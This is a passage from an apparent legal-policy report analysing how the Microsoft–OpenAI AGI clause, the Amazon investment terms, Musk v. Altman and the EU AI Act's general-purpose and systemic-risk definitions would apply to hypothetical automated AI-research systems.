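Reports disagree on how the 2023 test related to the 2019 definition. The Information wrote in 2024 that OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems could generate the profits, which implies that the profit test had replaced the 2019 definition. The Decoder, summarising a later report by The Information, describes an expansion of the original clause. Outlook Business joins "contractual AGI" and the profits with "or". The name "sufficient AGI" also allows the possibility that a system had to be AGI first and sufficiently profitable as well.

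| How the tests fit together | A narrow system able to earn $100 billion from sales | Version A, used only in-house |
|---|---|---|
| The profit test alone | Meets it | Depends on whether unsold ability or savings count |
| Either test is enough | Meets it | Same as above |
| Both tests are necessary | Fails | Fails |
| The 2019 definition, or profits already earned | Meets it once the money arrives | Fails at first; later depends on whether savings count |

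The test system fails the 2019 definition, so whether it counts as AGI depends on profit if the profit test either replaced that definition or was an alternative to it. But if a system had to pass both tests, no amount of profit would be enough for this one to qualify.

The choice of test would matter later if Version A started building broader systems. Suppose that within two years one of them can do most paid work but has not yet earned anything, perhaps because regulators are still deciding whether to allow its use. OpenAI could declare AGI under the 2019 definition if either test was enough, but if only the profit test remained, the board would have to defend a forecast of $100 billion in profit. That might be easy for such a capable system, though the costs of running it would reduce the profit.

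During the renegotiation, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed talk of imminent AGI as hype and, according to The Decoder, argued that the real test would be growth of 10% a year in the world economy. At that rate the economy doubles in a little over seven years. This test comes close to what "transformative" means, and a narrow research system could meet it if the systems it built spread through the economy. But the growth would come long after the research system was first switched on, and the delay would benefit Microsoft, whose rights would last until the test was met.

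### The expert panel of October 2025

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure in October 2025, and the two companies rewrote their AGI clause as part of the deal. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI the company made.

The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members or what would happen if the members disagreed, and they did not publish the definition the panel would apply. The reported profit test could hardly have carried over unchanged, because it referred to "maximum" profits and the restructuring abolished the caps that set that maximum. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the definition and the process remained the same, but they again did not publish the definition.

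As OpenAI described the process, the panel's review began after OpenAI declared AGI. The panel could stop OpenAI from claiming AGI too early, which Microsoft had feared, but it had no announced power to examine a system that OpenAI chose not to declare. OpenAI could have used Version A in-house for years without the panel knowing about it. If OpenAI had declared Version A to be AGI, a panel applying the 2019 wording should have rejected the claim.

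The new terms also made fewer of Microsoft's rights depend on AGI. Its rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its exclusivity and its rights to OpenAI's research still depended on AGI, as did OpenAI's revenue-share payments.

### Research IP and models used in-house

For a system like Version A, the important part of the 2025 agreement is the one on "research IP" (intellectual property), which OpenAI defined as the confidential methods used in developing models and systems. Microsoft's rights to it would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI gave "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research IP. All four versions fit that description because the company that built them uses them only in-house.

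The next sentence of the announcement makes this less certain. OpenAI added that, beyond that, research IP excludes model architecture, model weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to these. Version A is little more than a model's weights (its parameters) and the code to run them. Lockwood notes that the announcement left the boundary between research and non-research IP unclear.

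Two readings are possible:

- An internal model is research IP as a whole, weights included, and the exclusions apply only to other models. Microsoft's rights to Version A would then end by 2030.
- Only the methods behind an internal model are research IP. Microsoft would then keep its rights to Version A's weights through 2032, whether or not anyone had built AGI.

The phrase "Beyond that" favours the first reading, because it separates internal models from the exclusions that follow. The full contract may well settle the point. The word "intended" is also a problem, because OpenAI could plan to release a model and then change its mind, which would move the model from one category to the other.

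Suppose OpenAI finished Version A in 2027 and a separate, general model in 2028, and the panel verified the general model as AGI. Under the first reading, Microsoft would keep its rights to the general model until 2032 but immediately lose its rights to Version A, a narrow system that may have helped to build it. This is odd, but it makes commercial sense, because whoever has the best means of producing new models will soon have better ones than the model the panel verified. The negotiators evidently thought research deserved a separate, shorter licence, but they did not make a breakthrough in automated research the event that ended it.

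### The limit on Microsoft's own work

The Decoder reported that the earlier contract barred Microsoft from building its own AGI until 2030. The October 2025 terms allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with others, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds" until OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI did not give a figure for the thresholds, saying only that they were much larger than the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the day.

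"Size of the systems" could mean the total arithmetic in a training run or the number of chips in the computer, but the choice makes little difference here. If Microsoft had built Version A using OpenAI's methods, it would have needed 5×10^24 FLOP, or ten thousand chips for about two weeks. Leading developers were training on far more than that in 2025. Versions C and D are smaller than Version A, and Version B's 3.1×10^26 FLOP is within the range of outside estimates for the largest models of that year. A limit well above those models would not have stopped any of the four versions.

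The restriction also applied only to work "to develop AGI". Microsoft could have argued that a system able to do only research was not AGI, so the restriction did not cover it. OpenAI could have answered that people build an automated AI researcher in order to reach AGI. That seems a fair reading of Microsoft's likely purpose, but the argument would have helped OpenAI little because the system would have been under the limit anyway.

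### The end of the clause

The companies dropped the AGI clause on April 27, 2026, two months after affirming that it had not changed. Under the terms Willison quotes, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI may now license them to other companies too. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Field reports in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* that the companies also dropped the panel, and that OpenAI may never have to announce whether it has reached AGI.

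PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion and expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028. The payments will end when they reach a set total or on a set date, and either is much easier to establish than the arrival of AGI. Until then, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft as before if it built any version of the test system, or even a machine that could do every job.

Microsoft has also become less dependent on OpenAI's technology. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes Microsoft as free to compete directly with OpenAI, its partner.

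It is less clear whether Microsoft now has any right to a model that OpenAI uses only in-house. The April terms refer to "models and products". Version A is a model, but six months earlier the companies had classed internal models as research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly answered the question in May when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he said that Microsoft can commercialise OpenAI's technology only to the extent that OpenAI does so itself or with other partners. If OpenAI held back some research for safety reasons, Microsoft would not get it either.

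By that account, OpenAI could keep Version A out of Microsoft's products without an AGI clause, by not selling it. But Altman was answering a question about commercial rights, and the main use of an automated researcher is to improve its owner's next models, which requires no sale. The testimony did not cover the parts of the contract that would determine whether Microsoft could ask for a copy for its own laboratory.

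### Why *Musk v. Altman* did not define AGI

In his first lawsuit against OpenAI, in 2024, Musk argued that GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, could already count as AGI, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* reported. The complaint, which HackerNoon published, accused OpenAI of keeping the technology for private gain once it had crossed that threshold. It quoted Microsoft scientists who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early version of AGI, but they had also called it "still incomplete", which weakens Musk's argument considerably.

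To rule on that claim, a court would have had to choose a definition of AGI and apply it to a real model. But Musk withdrew the suit and filed a new one in federal court, and by trial the issue was whether OpenAI's leaders had broken promises about the charity. The claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

AGI came up repeatedly because it is in OpenAI's mission, but the court did not need to define it to decide whether somebody had misused a charity. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case", according to The Information, and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

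On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-member advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. KTVU reports that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Because the claims were dismissed as late, the court had no reason to decide whether they were right or to define AGI, which was only in the background of the case. Musk said he would appeal, but an appeal would first concern the deadline.

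Even a complete victory for Musk might have left AGI undefined, since the court could have found that OpenAI broke its promises without deciding how close it was to AGI. The trial mainly contributed evidence, especially the 2019 contract. A ruling for Musk on his original argument, that GPT-4 was AGI, would have rested on the model's breadth, so it would not have helped anyone argue that a narrow research system was AGI.

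### The "AGI era" remarks of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. At the press briefing, OpenAI president Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger. He described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange from the technology publication The New Stack.

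Brockman was right about the contract with Microsoft. The companies had removed the trigger four months earlier, so even a formal declaration could not have ended Microsoft's licence or OpenAI's payments. The remark would probably have had no effect under the older terms either. From October 2025 to April 2026, OpenAI would have had to declare AGI and the panel would have had to verify it. Before that, the board had to make the decision under the profit test, and Brockman was giving only his own impression at a product launch.

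Removing the clause also changed what OpenAI's executives could safely say. While the clause was in force, announcing AGI could have started a dispute with Microsoft over billions of dollars. By September, the same announcement carried no such risk. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

Siegler pays more attention to another remark from the briefing, in which Aidan Clark of OpenAI said that Astra was the company's first release where earlier models had played a significant role in supervising training. Siegler argues that if this kind of work accelerates, it will matter far more than any declaration of AGI. The models were general, so they are not examples of the test system. But they were doing part of its job, and that would not have triggered any version of the Microsoft clause.

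### Amazon's $35 billion

A second large contract may have contained an AGI trigger. *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* (Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, February 2026) reported that part of Amazon's planned investment might depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) added that Amazon would invest $15 billion at once and $35 billion later, and that the parties were still negotiating.

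They signed on February 27. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the agreement for the second part, provides for the purchase in three ways:

- Before OpenAI goes public, Amazon may buy any or all of the remaining shares whenever it likes.
- If a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs, OpenAI must notify Amazon within two business days, and Amazon must buy all the remaining shares five business days after receiving the notice.
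- If OpenAI gives notice that it plans to go public, Amazon must buy them all four weeks later, or five business days after OpenAI publicly files its registration statement, whichever is later.

The definitions of "Mandatory Funding Event" and "Specified Event" are blacked out. A Specified Event could apparently delay the purchase. The public version therefore doesn't show whether either definition includes an AGI milestone.

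On the day of the deal, Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire takes this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI milestone, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. Altman could have meant the remark literally and still have signed a contract under which AGI brought in $35 billion. The Microsoft deal would stop at AGI because Microsoft's rights would end, whereas the reported Amazon milestone would have triggered a payment.

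If the milestone was AGI, the result for the test system would depend on wording that nobody outside the deal has seen. The Charter's definition would exclude all four versions, but a looser definition might include at least one. Fortune (2026) describes AGI as AI that surpasses humans at "many tasks", and Version A might meet that if each part of research counted as a separate task. The milestone could also have been something other than AGI, such as a level of revenue.

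Amazon has since paid in full. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, citing a July 31, 2026 regulatory filing, reports that Amazon invested $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and the remaining $21.3 billion after June 30. Amazon gave no reason for the later payments, and OpenAI had not gone public.

Amazon probably chose to make at least the $13.7 billion payment. A Mandatory Funding Event would have obliged it to buy all the remaining shares together, but in the second quarter it bought well under half of them. The agreement allows a partial purchase if the law prevents a full one, for instance while regulators are still reviewing it. Otherwise, Amazon can buy the shares in parts only under the first route, by its own choice.

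It is less clear why Amazon bought the last $21.3 billion of shares. Fortune reported that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a public offering in June, but that alone would not have forced the purchase, because the deadline also depends on a public filing. Amazon may have wanted the shares. The agreement fixed their price in February at about $688 each, and by the middle of the year PitchBook was describing plans for a listing near $1 trillion, compared with a valuation of $852 billion. The undisclosed milestone may also have occurred in July, but nobody has produced evidence that it did, and the payment is not evidence that OpenAI reached AGI under any definition.

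Whatever the blacked-out words describe no longer has any practical effect, because Amazon's obligation under the agreement ended once it had paid the full amount.

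## When the EU AI Act treats a model as general-purpose

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not use AGI as a legal category, and AGI is not among the more than sixty terms defined in Article 3. The closest term is "general-purpose AI model", which is much easier to satisfy. OpenAI's Charter compares machines with humans, but a general-purpose model does not have to match people at anything or be advanced for its time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses "generality" to mean the range of tasks a model performs, regardless of what other models of its day can do.

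Two sets of duties depend on whether a model is general-purpose. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds safety duties for models with systemic risk, which it defines as a subset of general-purpose models. Neither set applies to a model that is not general-purpose, however dangerous it is.

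### The conditions in Article 3(63)

Article 3(63) sets four conditions for a general-purpose AI model:

- It is a model, as distinct from a complete AI system.
- It "displays significant generality".
- It "is capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".
- It "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications".

The article also mentions training on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting hidden parts of the data, such as the next word. The words "including where" make this an example rather than a fifth condition. The definition applies however a company brings the model to market. It excludes models still in research or prototyping before release, and this exception is closely tied to the Act's treatment of internal use.

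The integration condition is easy to meet because the article requires only that other products could use the model. Version A's owner keeps it in-house, but it could go into a coding assistant for machine-learning engineers, a statistics package or a tool for reviewing papers. The "competently" requirement is also easy to meet, since all four versions are better than any human in their own fields.

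The Act does not define "significant generality" or "a wide range of distinct tasks". Its best guidance on them is in the recitals, the numbered explanations that come before the articles. Courts use recitals to interpret EU laws, but recitals are not binding on their own. According to recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, "should be considered to display significant generality". Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model, because they can produce text, audio, images or video flexibly enough to suit many different tasks.

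Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change this definition. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks additions and deletions in the text of the Act, shows no changes to Article 3(63). The new definitions in Article 3 concern company size.

### The Commission's test

The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It approved draft guidelines on these rules in July 2025 and formally adopted the guidelines in November. The July text is the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and the FAQ on its AI Act service desk gives the same tests and figures. The 2026 amendments to the Act could not have changed these tests directly, because the tests are only in the guidelines.

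Under the guidelines, the Commission will usually consider a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate written or spoken language, or images or video from text. A footnote defines "text" to include code, so a model that wrote only computer programs would still count as generating language.

The Commission decided against listing the tasks a model must perform, because models and their uses vary too much. It chose training compute because it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. The figure of 10^23 FLOP is meant to match recital 98, since developers use roughly that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, a model of that size would reach the figure with about 17 trillion tokens.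 The Commission added the condition about output because it thinks language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and so gives it a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output.

| Version | Training compute, as a multiple of 10^23 FLOP | Output | What the criterion indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Text and code | General-purpose |
| B | 3,100 | Text and code | General-purpose |
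| C | 0.8 for each of the ten models | Text or code | Not general-purpose |
| D | 10 | Molecules | Not general-purpose |

Version C is only just below the threshold. The Commission's consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, as the law firm Freshfields noted, and each of Version C's ten models would have exceeded that. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that several of the small models it had used as reference points were unrepresentative, because academics and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

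The criterion is only indicative, so every result in the table is provisional. A model that meets it is still not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it lacks significant generality or can competently do only a narrow range of tasks, while one that falls short is general-purpose if, again exceptionally, it has the necessary breadth.

The criterion probably has more weight in practice than "indicative" suggests. The Commission expects companies to estimate, before a large training run begins, whether a model will exceed 10^23 FLOP. Version A's owner could make that estimate beforehand, but would learn how narrow the model was only after training it. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and according to its FAQ on them, that enforcement includes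 fines from August 2, 2026.

### What the excluded examples have in common

The Commission gives one example of a model that meets the definition, a language model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of text, much of it from the internet. Its examples of models that fall outside the definition transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, repair damaged images, compose music from prompts, make sound effects, play chess or video games, or model the weather or other physical systems. Nearly all of them are trained with the same amount of compute.

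These models fall outside the definition for two different reasons. A transcription model meets the criterion because it produces text and was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but the Commission excludes it if transcribing is all it can do competently. Chess and weather models do not meet the criterion because they do not generate language, or images or video from text. Their narrow range of tasks is a further reason to exclude them. The Commission makes a minor error in treating an image-sharpening model as meeting the criterion, since such a model makes images from other images and not from text, but the model is excluded either way.

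In each case the developer trained the model specifically for one task, and a user can ask it for only one kind of thing. A model does not become general because its task is very hard, as weather forecasting is, or because it can beat every human, as a chess program can. The test system's superhuman skill at research and the size of its effects on society do not count towards generality either.

Abilities that a model performs poorly do not count towards making it general-purpose. For example, the Commission describes a hypothetical sound-effects model that can also produce speech, but is not general-purpose because its speech stops making sense over a short conversation. The same reasoning would help the owner of Version B if the model could still do some of its old tasks badly, such as writing poems.

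These are easy cases, though. The Commission repeatedly writes that a model is outside the definition if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, but does not explain how to tell where one task ends and the next begins. None of its example models does work that people normally divide among several occupations, such as research.

### Is research one task or many?

Version A used fifty times the threshold amount of compute and writes both text and code, so its owner would have to show that it is an exception. The owner's best argument is that machine-learning research is a single task.

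Transcription can also be split into parts, such as separating a voice from background noise, recognising words, choosing between "their" and "there", and adding punctuation. The Commission still calls it one task, presumably because the user only wants the transcript. Someone who gives Version A a research problem likewise wants an answer, and the code, proofs and graphs are steps towards it.

*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) turns this intuition into a rule by counting the tasks that external users can ask a system to perform. A large company does its own accounting, sales and hiring, but it is still specialised if it offers the public only a few well-defined services. By this rule, a machine that takes in research problems and returns papers is specialised, no matter how many skills it uses to produce them. Without a rule like this, "distinct" would mean very little,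 because almost any job can be divided into dozens of smaller ones.

The purpose of the rules also somewhat favours the owner. The Commission explains that providers of general-purpose models have a special responsibility because other businesses build many kinds of products on these models and need to understand them. A model that is only good for machine-learning research would support far fewer kinds.

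Recital 98 is harder for the owner. Version A has 70 billion parameters, seventy times the recital's figure, and its 12 trillion training tokens are a large amount of data by any standard. It therefore meets the recital's literal test for generality, but the Commission does not treat that test as conclusive. The Commission would exclude a transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP, even though such a model could easily have more than a billion parameters. The owner can fairly argue that the recital creates a presumption, which evidence about the finished model can rebut.

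The opposing argument is that Article 3(63) requires a wide range of tasks, not a wide range of fields, industries or purposes. Writing a program, proving a theorem, designing an experiment, analysing the results and writing the paper are different activities with different standards of success. A program has to run, a proof has to be valid, and a paper has to persuade its readers. Companies hire programmers, statisticians and technical writers separately. The parts of transcription, such as telling "their" from "there", are not separate in this way, since hardly anyone would pay for a machine that did only one of them.

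The article's definition also depends on what a model "is capable of" doing, which fits poorly with counting the requests that users can make. Version A's owner could put it behind a screen with a single button marked "research" and remove the button the next day, which would change the number of services without changing the model. If the owner's staff can ask Version A to debug a program or check a proof, it can do these as separate tasks, whether or not anyone outside the company can ask for them.

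Recital 99 also supports this side. It describes text as a flexible kind of output that can serve many tasks, and Version A produces mostly text. The owner could reply that Version A is flexible only on technical subjects, but the recital does not specify how varied the subjects must be.

It remains unclear whether breadth within one field is enough. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers published before the guidelines, states that models "particularly good at a specific task", or at several tasks in one domain, may still have significant generality. That comes close to describing Version A, but the passage may mean only that a model with a speciality can still have general abilities, as when a model that is particularly good at coding can also hold a conversation about gardening. Version A has no abilities outside its speciality,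 so the passage may not apply to it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has a more explicit definition of general-purpose AI, which covers systems confined to one field, such as structural biology, if they can do many "sufficiently distinct" tasks there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* instead defines general-purpose AI by its ability to do a variety of tasks "rather than being specialized for one specific function or domain". Neither definition has legal force, but the disagreement shows that informed people can read "general-purpose" as including or excluding systems limited to one field.

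Version A is probably a general-purpose AI model. The Commission treats exclusion as exceptional, and Version A's five activities, which people do as separate jobs, cover a wider range than any of the Commission's excluded examples. Coding especially weakens the owner's case, because a model that can write and debug any program a machine-learning laboratory needs could probably write many other programs too, unless its developer had deliberately prevented this. The owner's best chance of exclusion would be to show by testing that Version A fails at coding, mathematics and writing outside machine learning.

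A direct measure of generality could make this classification less of a guess. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes one, though the study does not represent the Commission's position. A shorter presentation, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, names four domains to test: attention and scanning; comprehension and expression; forming concepts, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. The scores combine into a single measure.

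Version A would probably do well, because research draws on all four. The framework measures mental abilities, so a highly capable specialist can look general even if every problem it solves comes from one field. The Commission has said it may consider benchmarks in future, and doing so would probably hurt Version A's owner.

### Version C's ten small models

Article 3(63) applies to "an AI model", but Version C is ten models joined by software. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes recital 97, under which a model becomes part of a system when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. Version C as a whole is therefore a system, and the Article 3(63) test applies to each of its ten models separately.

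Each model took about 8×10^22 FLOP to train, or 80% of the threshold, and does only part of the research. The criterion indicates that none of them is general-purpose, and there is no obvious reason to make an exception. Their combined 8×10^23 FLOP is well over the threshold, but the guidelines do not provide for adding up the compute of models that a company trained separately.

Recital 98 makes the components' classification slightly uncertain. A component with 4 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, would take about 8×10^22 FLOP to train but have four times the one billion parameters mentioned in the recital. The Commission might also find one of the ten components broad enough to qualify, despite its low compute, if it read the literature, planned the experiments and wrote the papers. But that component would be doing a large part of the research by itself, which is not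 how Version C is supposed to work.

The Act has a separate category, "general-purpose AI system", for systems that can serve a variety of purposes, but Article 3(66) requires such a system to be based on a general-purpose AI *model*. A system built only from specialised models is therefore outside the category, even if those models together can do as much as Version A. The Commission observes in its FAQ that AI agents typically contain at least one general-purpose model. Version C is an agent that contains none, and the drafters do not seem to have considered such a system.

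### Version D's molecules

Version D used ten times the threshold compute but produces no language, images or video, so it does not meet the criterion. The Commission gives a very similar example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to model weather patterns or physical systems, which is outside the definition if that is all it can do.

A model that generates molecules as strings of letters and symbols, a notation chemists often use, probably wouldn't count as generating text under the guidelines. Someone might argue that it should, since the guidelines already count code as text. But the Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and strings that encode molecules are of little use for conversation.

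*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines ESM3, a model that works with proteins. ESM3 can generate new protein sequences, predict the shape a sequence will fold into, find a sequence that will fold into a given shape, label what a protein does, and improve a design over several rounds. It has 1.4 billion parameters, above the one billion given in recital 98. The paper argues that the recital makes it possible to treat ESM3 as general, but acknowledges that the Act does not specify whether generality within one domain is enough.

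The same argument might work for Version D if it has a similar variety of skills and more than a billion parameters, but it would be difficult to make. Here the criterion favours the owner, so the Commission would have to justify an exception. ESM3's five tasks are also easier to see as variations on one activity than coding and writing papers are. Version D is probably outside the definition. That would be less certain if a court accepted breadth within a single field for Version A, because it could hardly reject the same reasoning for chemistry without looking closely at how different the tasks are.

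### When later training turns a general model into a specialist

Version B began as a general model, and specialised training then left it competent only at research. Under the guidelines, a general-purpose model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities. Anything the same company later does to the model, or has done on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle. The guidelines mention "fine-tuning for specialisation" as one possible later step. Version B is therefore the same model as the general one it began as, even if the owner renames it.

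The Commission's FAQ explains that companies alter their models constantly and it is hard to say which changes are big enough to create a new model. Treating all descendants of one training run as the same model gives companies some legal certainty. The Commission adopted the rule "for now" and may revise it.

The rule identifies the model in question but does not fully settle whether that model is still general-purpose. The owner could argue that Article 3(63) is in the present tense and that Version B no longer "displays" any generality. The Commission could reply that the stages are all one model, which has clearly displayed considerable generality over its lifetime. The Commission's reply is stronger if the owner has kept the earlier general version and still uses it.

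The owner's argument also faces a technical objection. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), after most training steps that follow the main run, a model still relies on an internal representation that is useful for many tasks. Version B's other skills might then be dormant, and a little further training might restore them. But even if the owner proved that those skills were permanently lost, Version B could still do everything that makes Version A probably general-purpose. Version B is therefore the most likely of the four to meet the definition.

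The lifecycle rule could also change the answer for a system built differently from Version C. Suppose the company first trained one base model with 5×10^22 FLOP, made ten copies and gave each copy another 3×10^22 FLOP of specialised training. Each copy would have 8×10^22 FLOP behind it, as in Version C. But all ten would descend from the same run, so the Commission would regard them as one model. If it also added their training together, the total would be

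5×10^22 + 10 × (3×10^22) = 3.5×10^23 FLOP,

which is over the threshold. That single "model" could also do all the parts of research. Two systems with identical abilities might thus get different answers because of how their developers began the training.

### When another company does the training

If one company builds the general model and another turns it into Version B, the second company becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own duties, only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

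Training the original model took 3×10^26 FLOP, so the test's one-third threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The specialised training took 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of that threshold, so the second company would not become a provider under this test.

The threshold is relative because bigger models need more compute to learn from the same amount of data. A company could exceed a fixed threshold simply by choosing a large model to modify.

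The guidelines have a fallback for companies that do not know and cannot estimate how much compute was used to train the original model. If the original is a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold becomes a third of that figure, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The second company used three times that amount, so it would become a provider. The result therefore depends on what the company knows about the original model's compute, even when the models are the same.

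The company could avoid this with a rough estimate of the compute used to train the original model. Its own 10^25 FLOP is more than a third of that compute only if the original took less than 3×10^25 FLOP, so any reasonable estimate above that figure would be enough. The true amount is ten times that figure. A developer might well be able to make such an estimate from the model's size and the amount of training data.

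It also matters who controls the model's parameters. If the second company does its training through the first company's online service and never holds a copy of the weights, the Commission might decide that the first company is the one modifying the model. In that case the lifecycle rule would apply instead.

Compute is a poor guide to how much the model has changed in this example. With about 3% more training, the second company has removed nearly all of the model's general abilities and made it better at machine-learning research than any human. That is surely a significant change in both generality and capabilities, so the Commission could treat the company as a provider despite the small amount of added compute. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging such cases by changes in a model's behaviour,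 and Version B would almost certainly count as new under that approach.

The second company could also argue that it is not the provider of a general-purpose model because the modified model is no longer general-purpose. The more the company has narrowed the range of tasks the model can perform, the stronger this argument would be. The dispute would then depend again on whether research counts as one task or many.

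If the Commission simply followed the one-third test, the first company would remain responsible for the original model, while the second would have no provider duties for Version B. The Commission justifies duties for large modifications partly by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how they will change the risks. But the first company might be just as unable to foresee that a small modification would produce Version B.

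## Systemic risk, internal use and the research exemption in the EU AI Act

The AI Act reserves its safety duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, because of the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on a model or sell it. A company with such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

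Recital 110 mentions models "training other models" as a possible source of systemic risk, so the drafters had something like an automated AI researcher in mind. But the test system must first qualify for systemic-risk status, and its owner uses it only internally.

### Two routes to systemic-risk status

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

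Version B's 3.1×10^26 FLOP is 31 times the threshold. Version A reaches half the threshold, and Version D reaches a tenth. Version C's ten models together reach 8% of the threshold, and each reaches less than 1%.

A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The Commission expects companies to estimate this total in advance, so Version B's owner would have had to notify it while planning the original general model, long before narrowing that model.

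Version A could count as a model with systemic risk without its owner having to report it. The 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption, and a general-purpose model below it still counts as having systemic risk once it has high-impact capabilities. But under the Commission's interpretation of the Act, companies currently have to notify it only when a model meets a compute threshold. The Commission would have to learn about Version A from someone else, such as a whistleblower or the scientific panel. The panel is new to this work and first met in person on November 23, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

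The criteria for designation in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many businesses and people use it. Version A's lack of outside users counts against designation. Its autonomy counts in favour, and the European Commission's service desk advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive".

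### Dangerous models that the Commission cannot designate

Both routes apply only to models that are already general-purpose. Even if Version D could design nerve agents that no existing detector would recognise, the Commission could not designate it without first establishing that it was general-purpose. The same applies to each of Version C's ten models, even if together they could set off an intelligence explosion.

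Annex XIII helps the Commission slightly with Version D. It mentions "biological sequences" as an example of a model's output, so the drafters evidently did not think that producing them ruled a model out. But they may have been thinking of broad language models, which can also write out protein sequences.

The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold and add benchmarks to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It will probably need that power if AI research becomes automated. If Version A's discoveries cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 100, its owner could match a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP by using 3×10^24, well under the threshold. The Commission cannot use the same power to drop the requirement of generality, which would require the EU's legislators to amend the Act.

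### Comparing a specialist with the most advanced models

"High-impact" is a relative standard, which the Commission expects to rise as models improve. Version A outperforms every human researcher, but this does not establish that it qualifies, because the Act compares it with other general-purpose models. It must match or exceed the best of them, and the Act does not specify at which tasks.

If the comparison covers abilities as a whole, Version A fails because it can't draft contracts, explain medical results or write in dozens of languages, as the leading models can. If exceeding those models in a single ability is enough, Version A passes easily, but so would a modest general-purpose model that translated Estonian better than any other, and nobody would call that model a systemic risk.

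A more sensible interpretation compares only abilities that could cause large-scale harm. This fits the definition of systemic risk, which ties the risk to particular capabilities. It also fits the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Version A would then have high-impact capabilities even though it lacks knowledge of anything else.

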